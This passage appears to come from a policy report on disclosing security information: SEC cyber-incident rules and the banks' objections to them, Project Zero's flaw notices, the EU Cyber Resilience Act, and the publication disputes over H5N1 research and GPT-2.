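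Many commenters wanted disclosure delayed whenever the police were investigating. A few suggested that companies file a confidential report immediately, which the SEC would unseal when the investigation ended. That report would have recorded what the company knew at the time, and readers could later have compared it with the company's public account. Under the rule as adopted, the company files nothing until the delay ends.

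Delays also make the absence of a filing harder to interpret. The SEC expected that, barring extraordinary circumstances, investors could take it to mean that a company had not known of a material incident for more than four business days. An occasional secret delay barely weakens that assurance, but an attacker who sees no filing can't be sure that the intrusion has gone unnoticed.

### The banks' objections

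In May 2025 five associations of banks and securities firms, including the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), they complain that companies have had to announce attacks before finishing their investigations or repairing the damage. They also warn that early announcements can cause trouble with insurers and make employees less candid with each other. In April 2026 the same associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 106 as well, in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

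The 2026 letter calls Item 106 disclosures a potential "roadmap" for attackers. According to SIFMA, a description of how a company detects intrusions or monitors its suppliers could help an attacker look for gaps. Many companies also disclose which officers run their security, and criminals could impersonate those officers or send them phishing emails. This is plausible, but the letter gives no example of an attacker using an Item 106 disclosure. The rule requires companies to disclose managers' positions and expertise, not their names, and a criminal could probably find a large bank's head of security without reading its annual report.

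According to the same letter, the accounts have also become too alike. Companies describe similar frameworks, reporting lines and response plans, partly because they copy each other, so investors learn little. This is hard to reconcile with the first complaint, because if a hundred banks all write that their head of security reports to the board's risk committee, an attacker learns hardly anything about any one of them.

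SIFMA says the disclosures are both uninformative and dangerous, and this could be right in a limited sense. A filing can consist mostly of standard phrases and still contain one useful detail. A company also stands out if it omits a paragraph that nearly every other company includes, and the SEC acknowledged that uniform disclosures might make weaker companies easier to identify. These are reasons to remove particular details, but they don't show that a whole disclosure is a roadmap for attackers.

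The banks' objection about confidential reporting is stronger. Financial firms already face at least ten separate federal requirements to report cyber incidents in confidence, by SIFMA's count. CIRCIA, a 2022 law, will add another by requiring companies in critical industries to tell the government's cybersecurity agency about a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The agency can share what it learns within government but can publish it only in anonymous form. Officials can use such reports to warn other likely victims while the attackers still think nobody has noticed. A public filing four days after the company judges the attack serious may alert the attackers sooner.

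The associations also consider the Attorney General's power to delay a filing inadequate. A company has to contact the FBI or another agency and explain an attack it barely understands, and the government has to decide within the same four days. SIFMA says its members' experience shows that this process doesn't reliably prevent harmful disclosures, but it describes no case in which the process failed.

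The SEC's answer was that confidential reports help the government respond to attacks, but investors need public filings to price shares. California has since had to make a similar choice about AI incidents. Confidential reports seem better for warning other defenders, since they can include the technical details that the SEC cut from its draft rule. Companies can sometimes also warn the people at risk directly. The SEC cites a finding by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues that state laws requiring companies to notify people whose data had leaked reduced identity theft by 6.1%.

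### AlphV and MeridianLink

The associations also argue that criminals use the rule for blackmail. SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* gives the example of a November 2023 attack on MeridianLink, which makes software that banks use to process loans. The attackers were a ransomware group called AlphV, or BlackCat. Such groups usually lock a victim's files, steal copies, or both, and then demand money.

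AlphV said that it broke into MeridianLink's systems on 7 November and copied files without encrypting any, and that MeridianLink noticed the same day, according to *AlphV files an SEC complaint against MeridianLink for not disclosing a breach* (Dissent, 2023). MeridianLink instead said it discovered on 10 November that an intruder had accessed an ordinary user account, according to HSToday's *Will more threat actors weaponize cybersecurity regulations*.

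On 15 November AlphV published screenshots of its complaint to the SEC, which accused MeridianLink of having "failed to file the requisite disclosure under Item 1.05" (quoted in ITPro's *ALPHV ransomware group files SEC complaint against victim*). AlphV apparently hoped the complaint would improve its chances of getting paid. SecurityWeek believed that no ransomware group had reported a victim to the SEC before.

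The accusation was wrong because Item 1.05 did not apply yet, as Debevoise's *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023) points out. Even if it had, the deadline would have depended on when MeridianLink judged the incident material. If the company had done so on the Friday it says it found the intruder, it would have had until 16 November, the day after AlphV published its complaint.

AlphV knew about the break-in because it had committed it, not because of a filing, and it used the company's duty to disclose as a threat. In July 2025 four consumer and privacy groups answered this part of the banks' case in Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). They argued that such a threat gives a hacker no leverage, because the company doesn't have to report an immaterial incident and must disclose a material one anyway.

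This is a good answer for a company that intends to obey the rule. It is less reassuring in the first days after an attack, when the company may not know whether the incident is material and a complaint could bring questions from journalists and the SEC before it can answer them. But making all the reports confidential would not remove the problem, because a hacker could still threaten to tell a bank's supervisor that the bank had failed to report an attack.

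Consumer Reports also objects to letting companies stay silent until they have dealt with an attack, citing an IBM estimate that companies take an average of 258 days to contain a breach. The public learned of the attacks on SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare long before the cleanup was finished, and the repairs and criminal investigations still went ahead. These cases show that early publicity need not ruin an investigation, though it may still have done harm. The groups add that public filings can reveal when a gang is targeting a particular industry, or when several companies depend on the same faulty supplier.

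### Do company filings attract attackers?

In the study that best supports the banks, *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018) examined whether companies whose annual reports mention trade secrets suffer more data theft afterwards. The companies disclose only that the secrets exist, not what they are. About a third of the reports contained such a mention, according to the American Accounting Association.

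*Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds*, a University of Kansas news release (Diepenbrock, 2018), describes a study of 7,462 companies and 591 breaches between 2007 and 2015. On average, mentioning trade secrets raised the probability of a breach by more than 30%. There were only about 1.5 breaches for every hundred company-years, so the increase comes to roughly four extra breaches a year among a thousand companies. The link was stronger for younger companies and those with fewer employees.

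Companies with trade secrets have more to steal, whether or not they mention them. To try to account for this, Ettredge and colleagues matched companies that mentioned secrets with similar ones that didn't, and used a method that removes any lasting differences between companies. The link between mentioning secrets and being breached remained, which makes it more believable. But a company may start mentioning secrets in the year it acquires some worth stealing, so the effect of the announcement is hard to separate from that of the secrets. The researchers also counted only breaches that became public, and a company that is open about its secrets may be more open about its breaches too.

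Two other studies looked at what companies wrote about cyber risk itself, and the SEC relied on them when it adopted the rule. He Li, Won Gyun No and Tawei Wang found no statistically significant link between how specifically a company described its cyber risk and whether it later suffered an incident. An earlier study, by Wang, Karthik Kannan and Jackie Rees Ulmer, found that companies that wrote about their security processes were less likely to later announce a breach than companies that used more general language. Companies with good processes are presumably more willing to describe them, so this finding doesn't show that the descriptions themselves protected anyone.

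All three studies predate the 2023 rule, and the SEC warned that findings about the older, looser disclosures might not apply to compulsory ones. For now, there is some evidence that companies attract thieves by advertising that they have something worth stealing, but hardly any that describing their defences in general terms has the same effect. The line in the invented entry about Model K's ability to find software flaws is therefore worth reconsidering. Software makers can take it as a warning, but thieves can also learn from it that the weights are valuable. The effect would probably be small for a model about to go on sale, because its abilities would soon be obvious, but it could be larger for a model the company was keeping to itself.

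### What companies have filed

The rule did not lead to a large increase in announcements. In 2022, before it existed, the SEC counted 35 Form 8-K filings that reported material cyber incidents. In the rule's first six months, according to Consumer Reports, 17 companies filed under Item 1.05 and nine reported incidents under other items, such as Item 8.01, which is for voluntary disclosures. Some companies that filed under Item 1.05 had not yet decided whether the incident was material, or expected no serious effect.

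In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents. Consumer Reports counted only nine more filings under that item in the rest of the first year. It gives the year's total as 27, one more than the sum of its counts from before and after the statement. By SIFMA's count, Item 1.05 filings fell by more than half in 2025, while filings about cyber incidents under Item 8.01 had risen to about 50 since Gerding's statement. Both organisations have a side in the dispute, but both found that Item 1.05 filings fell.

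SIFMA concludes that Item 1.05 is unnecessary because companies are disclosing incidents without it. However, much of the shift to Item 8.01 is what Gerding asked for. A less innocent explanation is that some companies prefer Item 8.01 because it sets no deadline and doesn't require them to admit that the incident was serious. Outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart by counting filings, and they usually can't by reading a single Item 8.01 filing either, because the company holds most of the facts that determine whether an incident is material.

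According to the 2025 petition, SEC staff sent letters to most of the companies that filed under Item 1.05 in the rule's first seven months. SIFMA presents these letters as evidence of confusion about the rule, and some do show disagreement over its meaning. But they also show that the SEC reads the filings and questions companies about them. The filings seem to have improved as well. Consumer Reports quotes a review by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which found that later filings gave more detail about the affected systems and stolen data. Some companies thus disclose more than the rule explicitly requires, which makes it harder to blame the rule for every revealing detail.

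### The rule in late 2026, and Anthropic

The rule's future became uncertain in 2025. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) attributes this to a new chair, Paul Atkins, a new Republican-appointed majority and continuing efforts to repeal the rule. In January 2026 Atkins asked for suggestions on reforming Regulation S-K, complaining of an "avalanche of immaterial information". But the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), published that November, dealt with executives' pay and did not list Item 106 among the items to change. As of early December 2026 the SEC does not appear to have proposed repealing either item.

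Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so it has to follow the rule. Item 1.05 already applies. The SEC does not require Item 106 disclosures in the documents companies file before they list, so Anthropic's first should come with its first annual report.

If somebody stole the weights of one of its leading models, Anthropic would almost certainly have to disclose the theft. The SEC notes that a theft of intellectual property can be material before it has cost the company anything, if the company can foresee the harm. But most of a decision record would fall outside the rule. The waiver at Halden is not an incident unless someone breaks in. A decision to release Model K with leaky filters isn't an incident either. The test of materiality also concerns shareholders, and a model could help criminals attack thousands of other companies without doing much damage to its maker's profits.

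Where the rule does apply, though, a company has more reason to be accurate than in a blog post, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in its filings. If the imaginary company told shareholders that two employees must approve every copy of its model weights, but didn't mention that one site was exempt, it might have to defend that statement in court.

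## Announcing software flaws before they are fixed

The SEC does not require companies to say whether they have fixed the weakness behind a cyberattack. Google and the European Union both have policies for disclosing software flaws before the maker has fixed them, but to different audiences. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, publicly announces that it has found a flaw but withholds the details. The EU requires manufacturers to describe some unfixed flaws much more fully, mainly to government agencies.

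### Project Zero's early notices

Under its published rules, Google Project Zero (2019) gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days later, so that users have time to install the fix. If not, the team publishes them at the deadline. In July 2025, the team began a trial in which it also announces the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw.

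Willis (2025) announced the trial for the team and explained that many fixes are delayed in passing from one company to another. Suppose a chip designer corrects a flaw in the software that lets a phone use its chip. The phone's owner is still exposed until the phone maker builds the correction into an update and the owner installs it. A phone maker that knows about the flaw from the start can press the chip designer for the fix and prepare to ship it.

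In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) welcomed the extra pressure on software makers but worried that a notice that omits a flaw's severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google gains when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

Willis said plainly that the notices would not help attackers. Every complicated program has flaws, so news of another should neither alarm users nor show an attacker where to look. This argument is convincing for Windows, which is enormous, but less so for openh264, a much smaller video-compression program whose code Cisco publishes. Project Zero reported two flaws in openh264 on 8 October 2026, and an attacker who saw those notices knew the program was worth searching.

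### What the log gives away

Attackers can also learn from the number of notices. *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public log of the trial, lists 22 flaws that the team reported in Apple's image codecs (the code that opens and saves picture files) between 25 and 28 August 2026. By 3 November Apple had fixed eight, leaving 14 open. An attacker would have learned very little from a single entry, but 22 in four days suggest that this code contains many similar mistakes. Once Apple releases the eight fixes, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, see what was wrong, and look for the same mistake nearby.

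Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's, argued in a comment that AI would be well suited to this kind of comparison and that 90 days might soon be too long to leave a flaw open. He had not tested the idea. But Google already has an AI system called Big Sleep that looks for flaws and follows the same notice policy, and attackers can use AI too.

In return, the log gives outsiders a good record of how quickly makers respond. On 3 November it listed 57 flaws reported in 2026 that makers had dealt with. The median time was 42 days, and only three flaws took more than 90. Another six were past their deadlines and still open. Five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and Google had known about two of the five for 231 days. The previous year's log, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, shows that Google also took about 200 days to fix three flaws in BigWave, its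 video hardware.

These figures partly weaken Schneier's suspicion, since a company that wanted only to embarrass its rivals would be unlikely to publish them. However, 33 of the 44 flaws still within their deadlines were Apple's. That number depends heavily on where Project Zero chose to look, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how safe Apple's products are.

The log is less informative about the problem Willis wanted to solve. It shows when a maker finished its fix, but for 46 of the 57 flaws, the date on which the first known user's device received the fix is listed as "Unknown".

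Early notice warns phone makers and puts some pressure on the flawed product's maker while the flaw is still open. Readers could have calculated the same delays if Project Zero had published the dates after each deadline. It is hard to tell from the log whether early notice has made fixes arrive sooner, because the log has no comparison group of flaws that the team kept quiet about.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

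The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duty covers fewer flaws than Project Zero's notices. A manufacturer has to report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, but it then has very little time:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
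| 72 hours after learning of it | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | How severe the flaw is, anything known about the attacker, and details of the fix |

The report goes to a national computer security incident response team, usually the one in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally receives a copy at the same time. The national team then forwards the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available.

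The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If it is slow to do so, the national team can tell them instead. ENISA adds a flaw to its public database only once a fix or workaround exists, and only with the manufacturer's agreement.

Surprisingly, Project Zero tells the public about flaws that attackers may not have found, while the EU tries to limit what people hear about flaws that at least one attacker is already using. The EU's caution still makes some sense, because a flaw known to one gang becomes far more dangerous when other gangs learn about it. Users who are already under attack also urgently need instructions, which a notice like Project Zero's would not give them.

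The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, and ENISA opened its reporting website the same day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). In the first version, manufacturers had to type each report into a web form, in English, and could not send reports automatically from their own systems. In mid-October, the site still did not accept voluntary reports of flaws that nobody had exploited, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ENISA upgraded the site on 4 November.

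Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the system works. ENISA has to report on trends only every two years, and the first report is due by September 2028. Anyone can look up how long Google has left a Pixel flaw open, but probably only the authorities will know if a manufacturer files its 24-hour warning a week late.

### A store of unfixed flaws

While the EU was negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, 56 security experts signed an open letter against its 24-hour reporting rule. They included Vint Cerf of Google, one of the designers of the internet, according to SC Magazine's *EU urged to reconsider Cyber Resilience Act's breach reporting within 24 hours*. The letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of government agencies would share a live database of unfixed flaws,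 "a tempting target for malicious actors". It also warned that governments might use the flaws for spying, and that researchers might stop reporting flaws to manufacturers if every report led to many official notifications.

The signatories asked the EU to remove the rule or to change it. They got some of what they wanted:

| Request | Final law |
|---|---|
| Forbid agencies to use the reports for spying or attacks | The articles on reporting contain no such ban |
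| Require a report only after a fix is public | Rejected; the 24-hour deadline stayed |
| Exempt flaws that only well-meaning researchers have exploited | Largely accepted; the duty applies only if a malicious actor has exploited the flaw |

The letter also claimed that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists. In January 2024, a US government advisory board agreed that even non-technical information about an exploited flaw can help attackers (ISPAB, 2024). If they are right, Willis is wrong, and Project Zero's notices are riskier than Google admits. The risk probably varies by flaw, depending on how much code an attacker has to search and how much the notice narrows the search.

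ISPAB's example was WannaCry, a worm that spread through an old Windows feature in May 2017. It better illustrates the other risk raised in the letter, that a government may fail to keep its own store of flaws safe, because the worm used an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many users had not installed it.

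The EU responded to these worries mainly by restricting who sees a report. If a flaw has no fix or workaround, the agencies may share information about it only with those who need to know. In exceptional cases, the national team that first receives a report may also delay passing it on. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lists the permitted reasons. The team can wait if the manufacturer expects to have a fix within 72 hours, but must share the report if the fix does not arrive. It can withhold a report from a country whose own team has suffered a breach. It can also wait for a fix if the report contains enough information for someone to build an attack.

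The Commission's example of this last case supports the experts. If a vulnerable version of a program differs only slightly from an earlier, safe version, an attacker who knows which version is vulnerable can compare the two and find the flaw with little skill. A manufacturer can also ask that even ENISA receive only an outline at first, for instance because sharing the full report would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns that the manufacturer has filed a report, roughly what the product is, and the general nature of the attack, which is only a little more than Project Zero tells the public.

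These safeguards reduce the number of copies, but the store that worried the experts still exists. ENISA had the website tested before the launch and must tell the national teams and the Commission if anyone breaks in. The teams could then stop sending reports through the site, which would protect later reports but not any the intruder had already copied.

### What happens after a flaw becomes public

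*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a journal study by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, is one of the largest on the subject. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms to compare flaws announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws first reported privately to the software's maker or a security company. The study found that full disclosure speeds up attacks.

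The total number of attacks was about the same in both groups. In an article for LSE Business Review, the two researchers explain that attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure. They infer that defenders reacted faster too, since attackers drop a method when it stops working. This is plausible, but the alerts record attacks, not repairs, and some attackers may have moved on to something newer. The researchers decline to conclude that private reporting is better.

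Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure sped up attacks more when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. If AI keeps increasing the number of flaws that people find, most periods will be like this. However, the data come from 2006 and 2007, and neither Project Zero's brief notices nor the EU's private reports resemble the full disclosure they studied.

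There is more direct evidence for Schneier's view that publicity pressures software companies to fix flaws faster. In 2010 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. In this study too, however, the public generally learned more than Project Zero now reveals in the first week after it reports a flaw to a company.

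In an earlier study of attacks on decoy computers, Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar found that a patch can set off attacks. When a company patched a flaw that nobody had announced before, attacks rose sharply and then gradually declined, whereas they fell after a patch for a flaw that was already public. A patch shows attackers what was wrong, and they can use that against people who haven't installed it yet. Project Zero's 30-day wait gives users time to install the patch before the details are published, but it only helps against attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch.

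Attackers often don't wait for an announcement. The security firm VulnCheck found that nearly a third of the flaws attackers began exploiting in the first half of 2025 were under attack on or before the day they appeared in the public catalogue of software flaws. Keeping quiet about those flaws protected nobody, and warning users quickly could only help. The rest were attacked after publication, so the timing of the announcement may have mattered.

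### When to publish a security exception

Once a fix is available, attackers may learn about the flaw from the patch anyway, and an announcement gives users a reason to update quickly. Announcing a flaw before there is a fix can also be worthwhile if users can protect themselves another way, such as by switching off a feature. This is why the EU requires manufacturers to advise their users even while it restricts the technical reports.

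Publication is most dangerous when a weakness will remain for a known period and no reader can do anything about it, as with the waiver at Halden. Project Zero also publishes a date, but that date is the deadline by which the software's maker should have fixed the flaw. The maker may fix it sooner, so an attacker who starts working on an exploit may be wasting the effort.

The company could copy Project Zero's notice and write on 3 March, "We have made one exception to our rules for protecting model weights. It ends by 30 June." A thief would learn that there was a gap, but not which site or control it affected. Journalists and customers would know when to ask whether the company had closed it. This entry is much better than the original, but it still reveals more than publishing nothing would, and its value depends on people asking.

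It would also lack much of the force of Project Zero's deadline. A software maker knows that an independent team will publish the details after 90 days whether or not a fix is ready, whereas the imaginary company sets its own date and can move it. Threatening to publish the details of the Halden waiver on 30 June would be a poor substitute, because publishing them after a missed deadline would help a thief steal a dangerous model. A regulator that held the full entry could press the company without that risk. If the company extended the waiver, it should publish the new date and leave the old one visible.

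## Bird flu research and GPT-2: whether to publish dangerous results

Disputes about software flaws are mostly about when to publish the details, because a patch usually arrives and makes them much less dangerous. Some research results can't be patched. If scientists learn how to make a virus more contagious, the method may still be useful to an attacker in ten years, so the scientists have to ask whether to publish it at all. Biologists argued about this question in 2011 and 2012, and AI researchers did in 2019.

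The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the danger an information hazard, which he defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom infected people and hardly ever passed between them. In 2011 two teams with US government funding found signs that it could become able to spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo each made an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September, a month before any security reviewer received the papers.

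The reviewers belonged to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could advise the US government but not stop anyone from publishing. They deliberated for more than five weeks, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November they recommended that the journals Science and Nature print the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never asked for such a restriction before.

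The members were unanimous and explained their reasons in a statement that appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Until these experiments, nobody had been sure that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals. The board wanted governments to know this was possible so they could prepare, but did not want to tell attackers how to do it. Under Swire's model, information that helps both attackers and defenders should likewise be shared with a limited group. The government accepted the advice in December and said it was working on a secure way to share the details.

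### Why the board reversed itself

The secure channel never opened, partly because of export-control laws, which limit the spread of technology useful for weapons. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is normally exempt, but only while scientists share it freely. The two teams lost the exemption when they agreed to restrict their papers. When the board met again, foreign experts needed special licences to read the new drafts and had to hand back their paper copies.

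Freedom-of-information laws in other countries were another obstacle. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, including the researchers, to look for a practical solution. They agreed that redacting these papers wasn't viable, because nobody had a system for getting the details to flu laboratories around the world while keeping them secret, and the group thought health officials needed the information urgently.

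By the time the board reconsidered on 29 and 30 March, its only real choices were to recommend publishing everything or nothing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side:

| | Majority | Minority, on Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
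| Help to an attacker | Nobody could soon use the papers to make a virus that was both deadly and airborne | The paper would help an attacker directly and soon |
| Help to health officials | Knowing the mutations could improve monitoring of wild viruses | Monitoring was too weak to make much use of them soon |
| International cooperation | Secrecy could damage it | Important, but the benefits would take time |

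The revised paper clarified that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). But several members said afterwards that they would still have preferred restricted sharing, so the vote doesn't show that they had come to see the details as harmless. The majority also said the paper should leave out any further information that would let someone build a virus both deadly and airborne.

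The US government accepted the new advice on 20 April, but the Dutch government was still using export controls to hold up Fouchier's paper. Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to the National Academies.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore released the smallest of four versions and held back the others, which generally wrote better:

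| Release in 2019 | Size in parameters (the numbers that make up the model) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says the company used the nine months to study the risks and give other people time to adapt. Four outside research organisations studied the model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both.

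Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University built and published a similar one, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

OpenAI watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation, for signs that people were misusing GPT-2. It found people discussing misuse, a few of them with explicit plans, but no one misusing the model. OpenAI thought media attention had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily observe skilled groups, such as those backed by governments, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

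This evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to wait. OpenAI withheld its largest model for most of the period, so the lack of misuse could mean that the danger was small or that the delay helped. The last three months of waiting probably achieved the least. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's fake news stories, the ratings for the two largest versions differed less than those for the two middle versions.

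### The argument for withholding

Someone who wants to withhold a dangerous result has to defend four claims:

1. The result would give an attacker real help.
2. The attacker could not soon get the same help elsewhere.
3. Withholding the result would keep it from attackers.
4. Defenders would lose less from the secrecy than attackers would.

The bird flu case shows how hard it is to tell whether a result would help an attacker at all. Eighteen board members read the same revised paper by Fouchier, questioned him about it and then disagreed about whether anyone could soon misuse it. How much a result helps also depends on who the attacker is. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it. The forum users whom OpenAI watched were probably below this zone, and a government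 laboratory may be above it. Someone like a competent spammer would be within it. OpenAI saw little immediate risk from such people, but expected language models to become easier to misuse.

In both disputes, people who wanted to publish said attackers could get the result anyway. Participants at the World Health Organization meeting pointed out that the experiments used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing from a redacted paper. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though not together in one, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. The Brown students made the same point about GPT-2 by building their own version.

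However, the students were working from OpenAI's description of the model, and a scientist filling in a redacted paper would have the rest of the paper. Both tasks are easier than starting from nothing, so these examples are better arguments against partial publication than against publishing nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. Every team could say this, so they think researchers should ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow. Leahy's decision shows that researchers can persuade each other to hold back, but it protected very little once the Brown students had published.

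Even if secrecy would help, it may not be achievable. The US government could not build a channel for sharing the bird flu details, which would have had to serve laboratories and health ministries around the world. OpenAI had an easier task because it needed only a few contracts, and after long negotiations it shared GPT-2 with four partners. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a leak becomes more likely as the number of partners grows. Staged release can also fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

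Secrecy can greatly hinder defenders. Health officials need to know which mutations are dangerous before they can look for them in wild birds. In countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, redaction looked like a decision to withhold useful information from the people most at risk.

With GPT-2, OpenAI gave defenders much of what they needed without releasing every version of the model. In May it published samples of text from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, so that researchers could build programs to detect machine-written text. Samples from the larger versions were especially useful because detectors trained on them also recognised text from the smaller versions, while the reverse worked less well. OpenAI's best detector eventually recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time.

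Attackers can adapt to detectors, though. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell from at least 83% to 76%. Shevlane and Dafoe add that even a good detector may be impractical, because catching fake voices on the telephone, for example, could require monitoring everyone's calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare many misuses of AI to a weakness in locks that a researcher disclosed in 2003, which let someone with an ordinary key work out a building's master key. There was no easy patch, because building owners would have had to replace their locks by hand and give up the convenience of a master key. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They weigh only the effects on security, but mention separately that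 openness helps outsiders hold AI laboratories to account, which is the main purpose of a decision record.

### Revealing that something is possible

In its first recommendation, the board assumed that people could learn that airborne H5N1 was possible without learning how to make it. Bostrom's typology names both kinds of danger. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, pose a data hazard, while a general idea can pose an idea hazard even without the details.

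Publishing a method saves an attacker work. Knowing that something is possible removes one reason not to try and gives people more reason to continue after early failures. It can also suggest which approach to take. By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues thought relying on secrecy about GPT-2 was futile, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could do the remaining work themselves.

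Withholding a result can also draw attention to it. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 made the news, and when the company found people discussing misuse, it blamed media attention. An AI company that says a model is too dangerous to release will probably attract similar interest.

Revealing that something is possible is safest when the remaining steps are difficult. The H5N1 techniques were familiar, so an expert who knew the result might already have had most of what was needed. With AI, the remaining steps can be very expensive. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups that were already close to it, code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

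The invented entry about Model K reveals only that a model can find serious flaws in widely used software. A criminal gang could not build such a model from that sentence, and probably not from a much longer one. A rival AI company could make more use of it, because it already has the staff and computers and would know that the effort was likely to succeed. The entry would be riskier if it mentioned that a cheap technique had made an existing public model just as capable, since the gang could then look for that technique.

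### Publication since the two disputes

In biology, the US government has mostly tried to make the publication decision at the funding stage. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces a series of policies, the latest from 2024, that require officials to review certain dangerous experiments before funding them. A 2013 version for H5N1 allowed funding only if officials expected the results to be shared broadly, so the government was not supposed to fund an experiment whose results would be too dangerous to publish. The policies do not cover privately funded research.

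There was less progress on how to handle dangerous papers that had already been written. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that journal editors still had no systematic way to consult US government experts about them.

An AI company cannot easily copy the biologists' solution, because it often learns what a model can do only after training it. But before running a dangerous-capability test, the company could still decide what it would publish about each possible result. That would make it harder to cite security as a reason for hiding a result that was merely embarrassing.

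By 2023 some leading AI companies had become more guarded about their methods. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues report in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested the industry might have to stop publishing openly. Anthropic said it rarely published research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress, a reason that has more to do with competitors than with criminals. Wasil and colleagues think the release of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, probably helped others produce similar models sooner, partly through publicity.

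AI companies still publish a lot about what their models can do. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found cryptographic weaknesses, but withheld the details. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was close to what the NSABB first wanted for bird flu, which was to publish the finding but restrict access to the means of reproducing it. This is easier for an AI company, because customers can use a model on the company's computers without receiving the weights.

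Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up review boards, with members from their safety and security teams, to consider the risks before publishing research or sharing models. The NSABB's experience suggests that such a board might struggle to be independent. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the bird flu experiments, managed the NSABB and funded some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a member who favoured publishing both papers, said he had followed his conscience but admitted that he had thought about the risk of going against his funder. Members of a company's own review board would depend on the company for their whole salaries.

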